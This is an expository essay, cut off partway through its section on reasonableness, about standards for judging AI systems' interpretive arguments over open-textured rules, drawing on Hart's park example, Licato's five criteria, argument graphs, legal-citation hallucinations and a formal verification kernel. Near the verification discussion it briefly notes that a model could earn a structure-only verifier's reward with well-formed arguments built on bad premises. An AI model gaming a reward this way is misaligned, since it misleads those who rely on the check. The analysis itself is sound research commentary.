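# Standards of quality for the interpretive arguments of AI systems that apply legal and other rules

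## Rules with open terms and the arguments used to interpret them

People write laws, park bylaws, company policies and codes of professional ethics in ordinary language, and whoever applies such a rule has to decide what its words cover. Most of the time this takes no thought, but when it does, the person deciding usually owes someone a reason. An interpretive argument is an argument for or against a particular reading of an expression in a particular document. Judges have written such arguments for centuries, and AI systems now write them too. *Legal interpretation and AI* (Janeček and Sartor, 2026) describes lawyers who paste clauses and statutes into a chatbot and ask for competing readings, and judges who have begun to experiment with the same method.

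A robot or software agent that has to follow rules without a lawyer's help faces the problem more directly, because it acts on its reading. In *How Should AI Interpret Rules?*, the computer scientist John Licato (2021) argued that such a system should adopt the reading it can support with the strongest arguments. He proposed five standards for judging an argument's strength: cogency, reasonableness, persuasiveness, consistency with precedent and norms, and attention to future cases.

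### Open texture

The usual example is a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park, which the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or airplanes. Hart argued that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, since people could not communicate without some standard instances that nobody doubts. Around the core is a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. A judge can deduce what follows if a toy car is a vehicle, but not whether it is one. Hart concluded that if a decision in the penumbra is sound, it must be sound because of something other than a logical relation to premises.

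He returned to the park example in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, where he used the term "open texture". A term has open texture if, however carefully anyone defines it, there are still possible cases where it is unsettled whether the term applies. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann had coined the expression in 1945, and *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) goes through his examples. In one, a substance passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. Nothing in the past use of the word "gold" settles whether to call the substance gold.

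Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which better rules can remove. "Tall" is vague, but people who need a sharp line can agree that a man is tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. "Mother" was never vague in that way, but its open texture became apparent when medicine made it possible for one woman to produce the ovum, another to carry the child and a third to raise it.

Hart gave several reasons why even a longer and more careful rule would leave some cases open. Any definition consists of further general words, which have borderline cases of their own. The same is true of the canons of interpretation, the recognised types of ground on which lawyers defend a reading. Drafters also cannot foresee every combination of facts. Hart's deepest reason is that drafters have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee, so better wording could not record their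 decision. When they ban vehicles from a park, they have decided that peace there matters more than access for cars, buses and motorcycles. They have not decided whether it matters more than the pleasure of children in electric toy cars, because the question never came up.

Drafters can decide in advance what an open term covers, but the rule may then apply to cases it shouldn't. Janeček and Sartor give the example of a legal expert system, a program that applies rules an engineer has entered by hand. The engineer starts with "x is prohibited in the park if x is a vehicle" and, to save the park officer trouble, adds "x is a vehicle if x is a bicycle". The second rule settles the case of an adult's racing bike, but it also covers a small child's bicycle, which the officer would have let through. Unless the engineer has built in a way to grant exceptions, the officer can no longer easily do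 that. Legislators know about this problem and often choose loose words on purpose. Licato cites a traffic regulation under which vehicles must keep to the right "as far as is reasonably safe". No one could write a complete list of the situations in which that is safe, and any list would fail once a new situation arose.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller challenged Hart's idea that a rule has a settled core of clear cases. *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958) gives the example of a working military truck set up in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but as *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains, Fuller denied that anyone could know whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. If he was right, an AI system must consider a rule's purpose even where the wording seems clear. One can object that nobody needs to think about purposes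 to know that the rule excludes a family car. A defender of Fuller can answer that the family car seems easy only because excluding it serves any purpose the rule might plausibly have.

Either way, the gap lies in the rule and its makers' aims, so a more capable interpreter will still face it. Li (2026) goes further in *Metis AI*, arguing that tasks with open-textured norms will resist reliable automation whatever the model, so people should lead on them and AI should assist. That conclusion needs another premise, because human judges face the same gap and still decide by giving reasons.

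Experiments can partly show how often people differ over open terms. Licato, Marji and Abraham (2019), in *Scenarios and Recommendations for Ethical Interpretive AI*, took 76 phrases such as "making public statements" from professional codes of ethics. They paid online workers with graduate degrees to invent scenarios that were clear instances of a phrase, clear non-instances, or borderline. Other workers then rated how well each phrase fitted the scenario, on a five-point scale, and justified their ratings. The 2,425 ratings of 636 scenarios gave an agreement score (Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.296, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The design explains some of the disagreement, since the researchers chose phrases that brought competing readings to mind and asked for borderline cases. However, the phrases came from real rules in ordinary professions such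 as architecture and librarianship.

### The form and types of interpretive argument

Interpretation in the strict sense begins with a doubt. Macagno and Walton (2017), in *Arguments of statutory interpretation and argumentation schemes*, contrast it with immediate understanding, in which a reader takes a sentence in its default meaning and nobody objects. Once somebody does object, the reader needs an argument. Licato adopts a general form for it from earlier work by the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor and colleagues:

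1. Expression *E* appears in document *D*.
2. *E* has a setting *S*.
3. *E* would fit *S* if it had interpretation *I*.
4. Therefore *E* ought to have interpretation *I*.

The setting is the context the argument relies on, such as everyday usage or the document's purpose. For example, *E* could be "vehicle", *D* the park bylaw and *S* everyday English. If English speakers count bicycles as vehicles, then "vehicle" in the bylaw ought to include bicycles. An argument of this form is defeasible, meaning that a counterargument or new information can defeat it even if its premises looked good at first.

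In 1991, the legal scholars Neil MacCormick and Robert Summers identified eleven types of interpretive argument. *An Argumentation Framework for Contested Cases of Statutory Interpretation* (Walton, Sartor and Macagno, 2016) defines each in one line. In each type, the argument is that a term should have the reading that fits a particular consideration.

| Type of argument | What the reading should fit |
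|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning | What a native speaker would take the term to mean |
| Technical meaning | The technical sense, if the term and its context are technical |
| Contextual harmonization | The rest of the statute, or of a set of statutes |
| Precedent | Earlier judicial interpretations |
| Analogy | The meaning of the term in similar provisions of other statutes |
| Legal concept | The way legal doctrine has already worked out the concept |
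| General principles | Established principles of law |
| History | The understanding of the term that has developed over time |
| Purpose | A purpose one can ascribe to the provision or the statute |
| Substantive reasons | A goal of fundamental importance to the legal order |
| Intention | What the legislative authority intended |

The bicycle argument above is an argument from ordinary meaning. If the same bylaw provided for bicycle racks beside the playground, a cyclist could argue from contextual harmonization that "vehicle" must exclude bicycles. If a court had already allowed bicycles in another park under the same wording, the cyclist would have an argument from precedent.

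Arguments of different types often conflict. Janeček and Sartor imagine a boy, Tom, who wants to ride his bicycle into a park. The park guardian argues from ordinary meaning that a bicycle is a vehicle. Tom, or a lawyer on his behalf, argues from purpose that "vehicle" should exclude children's bicycles, because they help families enjoy the park and disturb nobody. In the formal model that Janeček and Sartor use, an argument can defeat only arguments that are no stronger than itself. Tom wins because they have ranked purpose above ordinary meaning for this case, and he would lose if the ranking were reversed. The ranking is an input to the model, so somebody has to judge which argument is stronger before the model can be applied.

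MacCormick grouped the eleven types into linguistic, systemic and purpose-based families, and set intention apart because considerations from any of the three can support a claim about what lawmakers intended. The list is not closed. The Italian jurist Giovanni Tarello had drawn up a different one in 1980, with fourteen types in Walton and colleagues' version and fifteen in Macagno and Walton's. It overlaps with the eleven but has separate entries for arguments against readings that lead to absurdity and against readings that make some words of the text redundant. A program that worked through only MacCormick and Summers's headings could miss both kinds of argument.

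### The guard robot and the charity scooters

Licato introduces his proposal with an invented story in which a homeowners' association buys a guard robot to enforce a single rule, "no vehicles in the park". The robot takes a plastic toy car from a child. A technician limits the rule to motorized vehicles and later adds an exception for those that people need for mobility. The manufacturer then supplies a neural network trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled cases of park rules being enforced. This works for a while, but then the robot bans a quiet electric motorcycle, although the association made the rule because of complaints about noise. It also blocks an ambulance on its way to an injured visitor. When a group of people arrive on mini-mopeds, it sends away those whose machines it classifies as vehicles with 50.01% confidence and ignores those at 49.99%. The technician can use the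 logs to explain why the robot treated the riders differently, but cannot justify it.

Each repair in the story fails in a way that Hart's account would predict, either because a case arises that the drafters had not imagined or because an aim becomes apparent that they had never put into words. The story proves nothing about real robots.

The association's last attempt replaces the vehicle rule with a noise limit. No motorized device that produces sounds of over 75 dB may enter the park, but the robot may allow "reasonable exceptions for ethical or emergency reasons" at its discretion. The number makes one boundary sharper, but the rule sets no distance for measuring the sound, and the exception clause is as open-textured as the word "vehicle".

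Then a group named Scooters for Charity arrives on gas-powered scooters for its annual fundraising picnic. Its leader argues that even if the scooters are too loud, they deserve a reasonable exception, since none of them emits more than 75.1 dB and the picnic is for a good cause. Licato lists, by type, the arguments an ideal robot would consider.

| Type of argument | For the exception | Against the exception |
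|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning | "Ethical reasons", as people commonly understand the words, include support for charities. | Motorized scooters are plainly "motorized vehicles". |
| Technical meaning | | 75.1 dB is above the threshold of 75 dB. |
| Precedent | Extremely minor breaches of noise ordinances were acceptable in the past if the event was annual. | |
| Analogy | On a road with a 75 mph limit, it is reasonable not to pull over a driver doing 75.1. | |
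| General principle | | The robot has a duty to enforce its rules consistently, and an exception endangers that. |
| History | The association has allowed this group's picnics before and considered them ethical. | |
| Purpose | The rule protects residents' enjoyment of the park, and they enjoy the picnic. | The rule exists to limit noise, and an exception would defeat it. |
| Intention | The authors did not mean to stifle charity. | The authors meant exceptions to be extremely rare and for extremely urgent reasons. |

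The arguments against an exception for scooters are weaker than their number suggests. The argument from ordinary meaning quotes an earlier version of the rule, but the final version covers "devices" and no longer mentions vehicles. With the wording corrected, this argument shows that the noise limit applies to scooters, and the technical argument shows that they exceed it. Neither bears on whether scooters merit the exception the leader is asking for. Only the arguments from principle, purpose and intention remain as reasons to refuse it.

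Arguments from purpose and intention also appear on the other side, so an argument's type does not settle its weight. The rule's history supports the narrower account of its purpose, because the residents had complained about noise. The text supports the case for the scooters on intention. If only urgent reasons counted, the word "ethical" would add very little to "emergency", and Tarello's argument from redundancy counts against that reading.

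Some of the labels also fit loosely. The speed-limit argument compares how officials enforce two rules, whereas MacCormick and Summers's argument from analogy concerns what a term means in similar statutes. The argument from history concerns how the association treated this group in earlier years, so it is closer to an argument from precedent. Several premises are factual claims that somebody would have to check, such as whether the earlier picnics involved scooters. Licato calls the list far from complete.

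### Good interpretations and good arguments

An interpretation is a reading of the rule, for instance that "reasonable exceptions" covers an annual charity picnic that exceeds the limit by 0.1 dB. An argument is a case for or against that reading. A poor argument can support a correct reading. For example, the exception could be right even if someone defends it on the ground that the scooter riders are polite. A good argument can also support the reading that loses.

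According to Licato, a good interpretation must be open to revision when new information arrives or the accepted meaning of a term shifts, be consistent with past decisions, and have strong interpretive arguments to support it. Openness to revision depends heavily on those arguments. If it turned out that the group had come on foot in earlier years, the argument from history would lose most of its force, and the association could check whether the remaining arguments still supported the exception. It could not do this if the robot had given only a verdict. Licato calls a system "interpretation-capable" if it can determine whether a reading of open-textured rules is correct by some normative standard.

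"Strong" is itself an open term. To give it content Licato turned to a survey by the computational linguist Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues, who had sorted the many existing measures of argument quality into logical, dialectical and rhetorical ones. He took a standard from each group and added two that his park examples had suggested:

- **Cogency**, the logical standard, asks whether the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it.
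- **Reasonableness**, the dialectical standard, asks whether the argument helps to resolve the dispute in a way that a general audience could accept. (Licato writes "reasonability".)
- **Persuasiveness**, the rhetorical standard, asks whether the argument convinces its audience. (He and much of the literature also say "effectiveness".)
- **Consistency with precedent and norms** asks whether the argument agrees with existing rules, earlier interpretations and the norms of interpretive reasoning, in which case Licato calls it "past-constrained".
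- **Attention to future cases** asks whether the argument gives guidance for later interpretations and considers the consequences of the one it supports, which makes it "future-constrained".

Licato acknowledges that the standards he added may overlap with those he adopted. He wants a system to maximize all five together. To do this, he suggests that it aim for minimal defeasibility, a state in which an argument is open to the fewest and weakest attacks possible, though the system can only approach this state.

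### What AI systems can generate

In 2019, Licato and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could automatically identify or assess interpretive arguments, much less generate coherent ones. Two years later, Licato saw progress, mostly from programs that extracted arguments from existing texts or filled in templates. But he wrote that even the best AI could not yet consistently produce a list like the one for the scooters.

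Language models have since changed at least the step of listing arguments. Janeček and Sartor asked ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, an OpenAI model, how to interpret "vehicle" in "No vehicles in the park", and whether the ban included bicycles and children's bikes. They did not ask for arguments or mention any canon. The reply first considered three possible purposes of the rule. According to the reply, "vehicle" probably includes bicycles if the rule protects pedestrians, may still include them if it protects the grass, and probably does not if it is about noise or engines. The reply then covered technical meaning (many traffic codes define a bicycle as a vehicle) and what the park's signs and layout might reveal. Its answer was "Often yes, but not always", with one reading for a user who wants to be safe and another for a user who wants the most likely intent.

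Much of this would pass as a competent student's answer, but the treatment of children's bikes is weaker. In the record that Janeček and Sartor print, which omits some passages, the model reasons that a child's bike is still a bicycle and therefore a vehicle, and adds that many parks tolerate small children riding slowly. This repeats the expert system's mistake. The model starts with the rule's purpose but relies on classification where purpose matters most, and it treats the child's entry as something officials overlook. Tom's own argument, that the rule properly read does not cover him, is missing.

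One exchange is also weak evidence about consistency, which Licato had doubted. The park rule is perhaps the most discussed example in legal philosophy, and a model will have been trained on many discussions of it. Janeček and Sartor expect more trouble with highly technical or very recent legislation, where a model may invent an authority because arguments of that kind usually cite one. They advise lawyers to treat a model as a companion that suggests readings and reasons, and to check every argument and reference themselves. Checking is difficult because the park question has no agreed answer to compare the output with. Evaluators have to rely on past court decisions or on panels of people who score how persuasive they find the arguments.

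## Cogency: whether the reasons support the interpretation

An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to its conclusion and sufficient to support it. Licato adds that a cogent argument can withstand counterarguments, chiefly those that someone with a stake in the dispute would raise. He gives the example of a traveller in Scotland who sees one white sheep in a field and concludes that all sheep are white. The premise is true and relevant but far from sufficient, since it shows only that Scotland has at least one white sheep.

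### The speed-limit analogy

One argument for letting the charity scooters into the park was that 75.1 dB is close enough to 75 dB, just as it is reasonable not to pull over a driver for doing 75.1 mph in a 75 mph zone.

Most people would accept the claim about drivers, but the argument also needs the unstated premise that 0.1 dB is as trivial an excess as 0.1 mph. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so a sound of 75.1 dB has about 2.3% more power than one of 75 dB, whereas a car at 75.1 mph is only 0.13% faster than one at 75. The scooter group could make the premise acceptable by replying that the rule is meant to protect people's ears, and that hardly anyone could hear a difference of 0.1 dB.

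The analogy's relevance is more doubtful. A driver doing 75.1 mph has still broken the limit, even if the police choose not to act. The homeowners' rule gives the robot similar discretion, but only for "ethical or emergency reasons", and the small size of a breach is neither. The analogy helps to show that an exception would be reasonable, but not that there is an ethical reason for one.

For the same reason, the group needs the argument about charity as well as the analogy. Even then, the comparison is with a single driver, while the scooters arrive together. Ten scooters that each produce 75.1 dB at the same distance from a listener produce about 85.1 dB together. The group can answer that the rule limits each device separately, but the total still matters to whether an exception is reasonable. A cogent version of the argument would draw a more modest conclusion, like the traveller's, that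 each scooter exceeds the limit by too little for the excess alone to be a reason for refusal.

### Canons as defeasible rules

In *Interpretation, Argumentation, and the Determinacy of Law*, Sartor (2023) puts all interpretive arguments into one logical form, which he calls defeasible modus ponens:

1. If P, then presumably Q.
2. P.
3. Therefore Q, as long as there is no valid reason to the contrary.

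He borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Someone born in Bermuda is presumably a British citizen, and Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British citizen. If both his parents turn out to be citizens of another country, the conclusion fails although both premises are still true, which could not happen in a deductive argument.

The first line comes from an interpretive canon. For the canon of ordinary language, P is "reading expression *E* as including *C* fits ordinary language" and Q is "one should read *E* as including *C*". For the canon of purpose, P is that the reading fits the rule's purpose. In *Pragmatic Maxims and Presumptions in Legal Interpretation*, Macagno, Walton and Sartor likewise treat the canons as presumptions that hold by default.

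Sartor describes several ways to attack such an argument, using the British case of *Dunnachie v Kingston-upon-Hull City Council*. An unfairly dismissed employee wanted compensation for humiliation and distress. The statute tied compensation to his "loss", and the employer argued that in ordinary English the word means financial loss. One reply, which Sartor notes others call undermining, is to deny the premise, for example by producing a dictionary entry that applies "loss" to non-monetary harms. Another, rebuttal, is to argue for an incompatible conclusion, here that the word should cover injured feelings because the wider reading would protect workers better and deter unfair dismissal.

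The employer might then undercut the employee's argument, which means denying that its premises support its conclusion in these circumstances. A textualist, who gives priority to the wording, would say that arguments from purpose count only where the wording is ambiguous, and that "loss" is unambiguous. Sartor calls that assumption disputable, and the employee could attack it in turn.

These attacks correspond roughly to the tests of cogency. A successful undermining attack shows that a premise is unacceptable, and a successful undercutting attack shows that the premises are irrelevant in this case. A rebuttal can leave the premises acceptable and relevant but show that they are insufficient, given the reasons on the other side. Judging whether the premises of an interpretive argument are sufficient therefore requires considering the opposing reasons too.

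### Tom's bicycle step by step

Janeček and Sartor draw the dispute over Tom's bicycle as a graph of arguments. The park guardian's side runs as follows:

1. In ordinary language, "vehicle" covers any means of transport that can carry a person.
2. So reading "vehicle" as including bicycles fits ordinary language.
3. By the canon of ordinary language, one should read "vehicle" as including bicycles.
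4. If one should read it that way, anything that is a bicycle is a vehicle.
5. Tom's device is a bicycle, so it is a vehicle.

Tom's side is shorter:

1. If "vehicle" excludes children's bicycles, families can enjoy the park more, and nobody else's peace or safety suffers much.
2. So reading "vehicle" as excluding children's bicycles fits the rule's purpose.
3. By the canon of purpose, one should read "vehicle" as excluding children's bicycles.

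The conclusions at step 3 are incompatible, so each argument rebuts the other. To decide between them, Janeček and Sartor label every argument "in" or "out". An argument is out if an argument that is in attacks it, and in otherwise. Janeček and Sartor rank purpose above ordinary meaning, so the guardian's attack on Tom's argument has no effect, and Tom's argument is in. His attack on the guardian's step 3 succeeds, so that step is out, and so is the conclusion that depends on it, that Tom's device is a vehicle.

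Tom has not denied the guardian's first two steps. English speakers may well call his bicycle a vehicle, and the guardian loses anyway.

Tom's argument also defeats more of the guardian's case than Tom needs it to. In Sartor's terms, reading "vehicle" as including bicycles means holding that all bicycles are vehicles. Once that conclusion is defeated, the guardian has no argument left for stopping an adult on a racing bike. The guardian can avoid this by arguing for the narrower claim that "vehicle" includes adults' bicycles, which Tom's argument does not attack.

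### When canons conflict

Without the assumption that purpose is stronger, the rules allow two labellings of the graph, one with the guardian's argument in and Tom's out, and one with the reverse. Sartor calls an argument "justified" if it is in on every labelling the rules allow and "merely defensible" if it is in on only some of them. Here both arguments are merely defensible.

When a court cannot settle a disputed fact, it can rule against the party that had the burden of proving it. Sartor points out that the burden of proof does not usually apply to questions of interpretation. The result stays indeterminate until someone establishes that one argument prevails.

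Some conflicts between readings can remain unresolved without harm. A worker who asks only for the money he lost will win whether "loss" means financial loss alone or also includes injured feelings. A motorist cannot enter the park whichever reading of "vehicle" Tom and the guardian settle on. An AI system could save work by first checking whether the competing readings lead to different decisions.

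When grounds conflict, the system needs a further argument about which has priority. Sartor treats this as an attack on an attack. The arguments from purpose and ordinary meaning attack each other, and an argument that purpose prevails cancels only the attack from ordinary meaning. In his example, purpose prevails because the purpose-based reading of "loss" promotes constitutional values, which override ordinary language. Tom would need a reason suited to a park bylaw, perhaps that its drafters chose an everyday word without trying to define it. The guardian could reply that visitors should be able to tell from the sign alone what they may bring in.

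In Sartor's framework, however, a bare claim also counts as an argument. Tom's argument would be labelled "in" even if a programmer had entered the ranking "purpose prevails" without giving a reason. The label is therefore evidence of cogency only if a cogent argument supports the ranking.

Ranking the canons may also fail to resolve a dispute, because the same canon can support both sides. In *Dunnachie*, the wider reading of "loss" serves the purpose of discouraging unfair dismissal and the narrower reading serves the purpose of discouraging litigation, so someone still has to rank the purposes.

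*Case Frames and Case-Based Arguments in Statutory Interpretation* (Araszkiewicz, 2024) describes "second-order directives" that lawyers use to decide in what order to apply the canons and which canons are stronger by default. In one established account, the interpreter starts with the language and accepts a clear result unless there is a reason to consider the wider legal system. The interpreter then considers purpose only if there is a reason to go further still. Under that account, the guardian starts with the advantage, and Tom has to justify departing from the ordinary meaning. Accounts differ between countries, branches of law and types of proceeding.

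The directives are themselves defeasible, as a Polish tax case from 2011 illustrates. A company wanted a tax exemption that depended on its "incurring the cost" of something. The tax authority said the company must actually have incurred the cost, while the company said it was enough to document the cost and record it in its books. Polish textbooks recommend a strict linguistic reading of tax exemptions, and the linguistic canon gave the authority some support. But the Supreme Administrative Court ruled for the company, because the regulation's history, its purpose and its fit with accounting law supported the company's reading. The court held that an interpreter must not rely solely on the language of a single provision. A program with the textbook ranking built in would have favoured the tax authority's reading.

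### How AI arguments fail the tests

An argument most plainly fails on acceptability when it relies on an authority that does not exist. An argument from precedent, for example, fails if there is no precedent, however coherent the rest of it is. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, recall that soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, advocates began to rely on citations that the software had made up. The best-known example is the American case *Mata v. Avianca*.

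Janeček and Sartor cite tests published in 2025 by Magesh and others, which found hallucinations in 17–34% of benchmarked legal queries. "Hallucination" here means any false or unverified information, so the figure covers more than invented cases. The tests predate the models of 2026. Developers of specialised legal tools try to reduce hallucinations with retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents from a database and adds them to the user's question. Invented authorities are at least easy to detect, because anyone with access to the case reports can look them up.

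A real authority can still be irrelevant to the case. Linna and Linna list several things a system must get right to determine whether a source applies. The law must have been in force when the events took place, and no higher-ranking norm may override it. The system must know whether a special statute displaces a general one, which may depend on whether a party is legally a consumer. It must also separate the grounds of an earlier judgment from remarks made in passing. Linna and Linna discuss these as challenges and did not test how often AI systems fail at them. Retrieval is only a partial remedy because it can fetch a genuine document that does not govern the case.

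Failures of sufficiency are harder to spot in a single answer. They become clear when AI systems give opposite readings of the same rule on the same facts, because at least one reading then lacks sufficient support, however convincing each may look. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The study used 56 rules from Claude's constitution, a list of principles that the company Anthropic uses to train its AI model Claude. Five other models judged whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied with each rule.

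For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five models disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations tested. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of conversations. These figures somewhat overstate the conflict, because disagreement by one model is enough to count and many of the rules are vaguer than a typical statute. The models had between 27 and 70 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

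He and colleagues then took the five rules with the most disagreement and told every model to follow one of 12 interpretive strategies, most of them adapted from canons that American courts use. They measured disagreement by entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of models that gave each answer. Entropy is zero when all the models agree and highest when they split evenly. Across 5,000 conversations, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no strategy to follow. Many strategies reduced disagreement about a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

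Agreement among models given the same instruction does not show that their interpretation is cogent. If five models are told to read a rule narrowly, they may all reach the narrow reading even though no one has argued that it is right. The choice of canon is an input, as the ranking was in Tom's case.

A model given no instruction on how to read a rule still chooses between a broad and a narrow reading. He and colleagues examined conversations that models judged one way when told to read a rule broadly, in line with its purpose, and the opposite way when told to read it narrowly, in line with its text. With no instruction, all five models sided with the broad reading more often than not, though for a few rules, including one against toxicity and racism, most of them favored the narrow one. A user who asks such a model for a verdict gets one that in effect depends on ranking one way of reading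 above the other, with no argument for that ranking.

The wording of the question can also change a model's answer. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) re-examined published experiments in which scholars, lawyers and a judge had asked language models to interpret contracts and statutes. They concluded that the results were brittle and often arbitrary, and that a method is unreliable if small changes to the prompt or the system reverse its output. They compared such an experiment to a survey of one person by an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. The study by He and colleagues varied the model and the canon but not the phrasing of the question, so its percentages do not measure this problem.

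A user should therefore not treat a single answer as settled. If the system gives different readings when asked "Does the ban include bicycles?" and "Are bicycles allowed under the ban?", the user has two arguments to compare and no reason yet to prefer either.

### A model's answer as evidence of ordinary meaning

The guardian's argument against Tom begins with a premise about how English speakers use the word "vehicle". Judges usually support such a premise with dictionaries, and scholars have proposed surveys and searches of large text collections. In *Generative Interpretation*, Arbel and Hoffman (2024) propose using language models instead. They write about contracts and coined the term in their title.

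Their opening example comes from Hurricane Katrina, when the levees of New Orleans broke and insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded damage from a "flood". Policyholders argued that "flood" might not cover water damage caused by people, in this case negligent army engineers. A federal appeals court ruled for the insurers after consulting four dictionaries, an encyclopedia and two treatises, among other sources. Critics still accused it of using the dictionaries misleadingly and of favouring business.

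Arbel and Hoffman used embedding models, which turn a phrase into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that related phrases get vectors pointing in similar directions. They measured the cosine distance from the policy's exclusion clause to various phrases. This distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is zero when the vectors point the same way. Single models gave results that seemed sensible but fragile, so the researchers combined ten models.

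As a check, Arbel and Hoffman included "police" and "tears of joy", which lay farther from the clause than "heavy rainfall" or "severe storm". The distances did not separate floods with natural causes from floods with human ones. They think this supports the court and counts against Louisiana courts that had refused to apply the exclusion to burst water mains.

Distance is a doubtful measure of whether a clause covers something. Arbel and Hoffman observe that "fire" lay closer to the flood clause than "tears of joy" did, possibly because fire is another commonly insured hazard. Nobody thinks that a flood exclusion covers fire. Distance reflects how strongly phrases are associated, and they can be associated for many reasons besides one covering the other. "Bicycle" would presumably lie close to "vehicle" even if English speakers did not count bicycles as vehicles.

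Arbel and Hoffman distinguish a sensible result from a correct one, and they do not claim to have proved the court right. They say that judges must decide how close is close enough. They argue mainly by comparing their method with current practice. Anyone can rerun their published code at little cost, whereas a judge can choose among dictionaries until one supports the preferred result. This openness is an advantage, but it does not show that the method measures what it is meant to measure.

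Some judges have experimented with language models. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked them about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained" in two concurring opinions in 2024. In the second, he compared the outputs of different models.

Grimmelmann and colleagues object that such methods have two gaps. The reliability gap is the instability they found in the published experiments. The epistemic gap is that nobody has shown that the outputs measure what the relevant community of speakers means by a word. They imagine researchers trying to find the temperature of the sun's surface by asking people about it. A larger sample and a stricter protocol would make the survey more reliable, but it would still measure opinions about the sun. Similarly, averaging ten embedding models makes the flood result steadier without showing that it measures meaning.

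Waldon, Schneider and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, which Grimmelman and colleagues cite with approval. According to Janeček and Sartor, Waldon and colleagues think judges should use language models to brainstorm more readings and arguments to consider, but should not treat the suggestions as authoritative.

The epistemic gap is partly empirical. Researchers could ask a model about many disputed words and compare its answers with those of the people whose usage counts, such as policyholders or park visitors. If they matched closely, even when the question was reworded, the model's answers would be acceptable evidence of ordinary meaning. Until then, a model's statement that people call bicycles vehicles is an untested hypothesis. Confirming it would support only the first step of the guardian's argument, which Tom could accept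 and still win.

### Formal verification of an argument's structure

If models are good at producing arguments but unreliable, another program could check their work. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes this for law, modeled on recent mathematical AI in which a language model suggests steps of a proof and separate software accepts or rejects each one. In the paper's design, a language model translates legal rules into a formal language that extends Catala, a programming language for statutes. A small program called the kernel, which runs independently of the model, then checks the translation.

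Catala represents a general rule together with its exceptions. If exactly one exception yields a result, the program returns it. If two or more do, the program reports a conflict. If none does, the program applies the general rule when its condition holds and reports a gap when it doesn't. This works well for rules that leave nothing to judgment, such as one that moves a filing deadline from a Sunday to the next working day. For such rules, Heydari and Leowald claim that the kernel can guarantee a correct calculation if the formal version of the rule is correct.

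They claim less for open-textured rules. Their example is the Commerce Clause of the US Constitution, which lets Congress regulate commerce between the states. They use five factors to decide whether an activity substantially affects that commerce, including whether the activity is economic and whether its link to interstate commerce is too remote. The language model marks each factor as supporting the regulation, opposing it or neutral, and must write a justification. The kernel checks that the model has addressed all five factors in the right order and that its marks are consistent with one another.

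These checks address part of cogency, because a missing factor or an invalid step between premises and conclusion can leave an argument insufficient. Heydari and Leowald also want the kernel to confirm that a cited case exists and that the argument states its grounds faithfully. That would catch invented authorities, but they leave extending the kernel to this kind of argument for future work.

The kernel cannot determine whether an activity is economic in nature. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that the system can guarantee that the model addresses the question at the right stage and follows the answer, but not that the answer is correct. The system therefore does not establish that the premises are acceptable.

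The kernel also cannot guarantee that the formal rules match the law. One rule in the Commerce Clause example is that if an activity is not economic, the regulation fails regardless of the other factors. That rule is itself an interpretation of the Supreme Court's cases, and someone has to defend it before the kernel enforces it. Heydari and Leowald cite a study in which 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote for French tax law was syntactically valid, but syntactically valid code can still state the wrong rule.

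Heydari and Leowald also hope to use the kernel's verdicts to train better models, and argue that a model cannot game a reward that depends on a sound verifier. Their argument is more persuasive for deadlines than for open-textured rules. Where the kernel certifies only structure, a model can get the reward for a complete and well-ordered argument from bad premises. They have not yet compared their design with ordinary legal AI, so there is no evidence of how often this would happen.

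A kernel for the park's noise rule could require the robot to state whether each scooter exceeds 75 dB, whether there is an ethical or emergency reason for an exception, and whether the exception would be reasonable. If the robot wrote that the exception was reasonable because the riders were polite, the argument would satisfy the kernel.

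## Reasonableness: whether a general audience could accept the argument

An argument can have a valid structure and still start from a premise that hardly anyone shares. One professional code requires software engineers to balance their own interests, and those of employers, clients and users, with "the public good". Licato imagines an engineer whose program destroys all the world's computers. The engineer argues that this serves the public good because it lets humanity return to a state of nature. Licato expects most people to dismiss the argument quickly, and asks on what basis they may do so. They might reject it as unreasonable because people in general could not accept the engineer's premise, or because the engineer has not answered the obvious objections to it.

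### Two definitions

Writers on argument quality disagree about which of these faults makes an argument unreasonable. For Licato, reasonableness depends on how reasonable an argument is to a "global" or general audience, while cogency concerns a specific target audience. He suggests that a system could test cogency by anticipating objections from people with an interest in the interpretation, and reasonableness by anticipating objections from the public.

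He took both terms from a taxonomy of 15 dimensions of argument quality, but the taxonomy assigns the audiences differently. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) derived it from existing theories in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025), which Wachsmuth co-authored, restates it. In that version, cogency depends on the premises and the conclusion, not on any particular audience, while persuasiveness is an argument's power to influence a target audience. Reasonableness has three parts. The target audience, which need not be a general one, must accept both that the arguments are worth considering and the way the speaker presents them. The arguments must also help to resolve the issue, and they must adequately rebut the counterarguments.

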